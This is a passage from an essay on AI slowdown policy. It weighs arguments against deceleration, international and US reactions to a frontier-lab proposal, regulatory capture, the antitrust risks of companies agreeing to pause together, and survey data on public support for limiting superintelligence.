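Opponents of any slowdown have a serious argument that faster AI would save people who will otherwise die. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has suggested on these grounds that decelerating AI is akin to murder. The history of drug regulation shows that delay can lead to many deaths. But by Andreessen's reasoning, testing new medicines would also be akin to murder, and his comparison leaves out the people AI might kill. A slowdown at the frontier would also leave existing models in use. 80,000 Hours argues that these could transform science and medicine on their own, and that people have barely begun to use them.

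Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's leaders did not welcome it either, and the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wants China's cooperation but also tighter controls on chip exports to China. The New Indian Express cites a game-theory model in which a country that is behind stops racing when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it has fewer chips. If the model is right, sharing evidence about incidents could do more to bring about an agreement than export controls. Washington has since taken steps to set up an incident hotline with Beijing.

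Trump also called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express notes that the economist George Stigler answered this decades ago by arguing that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance.

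Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which protects small firms but could still burden a challenger that is catching up. In 2025, Brennan and colleagues feared a different form of regulatory capture, in which the industry would obtain a weak federal law that stopped states from passing stronger ones. Amodei now says that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. His company's interests are a reason to examine his proposals closely, but they don't reduce the danger.

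Fist and Khan expect that if automated AI research caused serious harm, the public would demand action, and politicians might respond with badly designed rules. Their example is a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow research but also stop people from using new computing power for anything else. People who dislike regulation therefore have some reason to help design narrow rules in advance.

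### Why companies cannot simply agree to wait

If waiting puts a company at a disadvantage because its rivals keep going, they could all agree to wait together, but that may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output.

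The outcome would depend mainly on which of two tests a court applied. A court can treat an agreement whose only purpose is to limit production as illegal without examining its effects, and Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification would be unlikely to save a slowdown judged this way. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court instead weighs its benefits to competition against the harm. Even then, safety may count for little. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

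Companies that promise each other to slow down take a large legal risk. They are much safer if they jointly fund safety research and each decide separately when to release their models, but then none of them can be sure the others will wait. Existing law gives research partnerships only partial protection.

A company that delays on its own, as Anthropic did in November, has made no agreement with a competitor and can admit outside evaluators without its rivals' consent. Amodei acknowledges that companies would need the government to mediate or to waive antitrust rules if they wanted to coordinate limits. Legislation would be simpler, because each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. Antitrust law therefore shifts the decision about when to resume from the companies towards the state.

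### What the public wants

Two-thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours. That supports slowing down in general, but it is little help in deciding how, because someone with this view might want a six-week delay, a treaty lasting decades or a permanent ban.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a more specific survey of American adults in October 2025. It found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The Statement on Superintelligence makes public support a condition of lifting the ban, so lifting it would depend on how many people would accept superintelligence once scientists agreed that it was safe. The survey's 64 per cent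 figure does not show this, because it combines people who would wait with people who would give up superintelligence for good.
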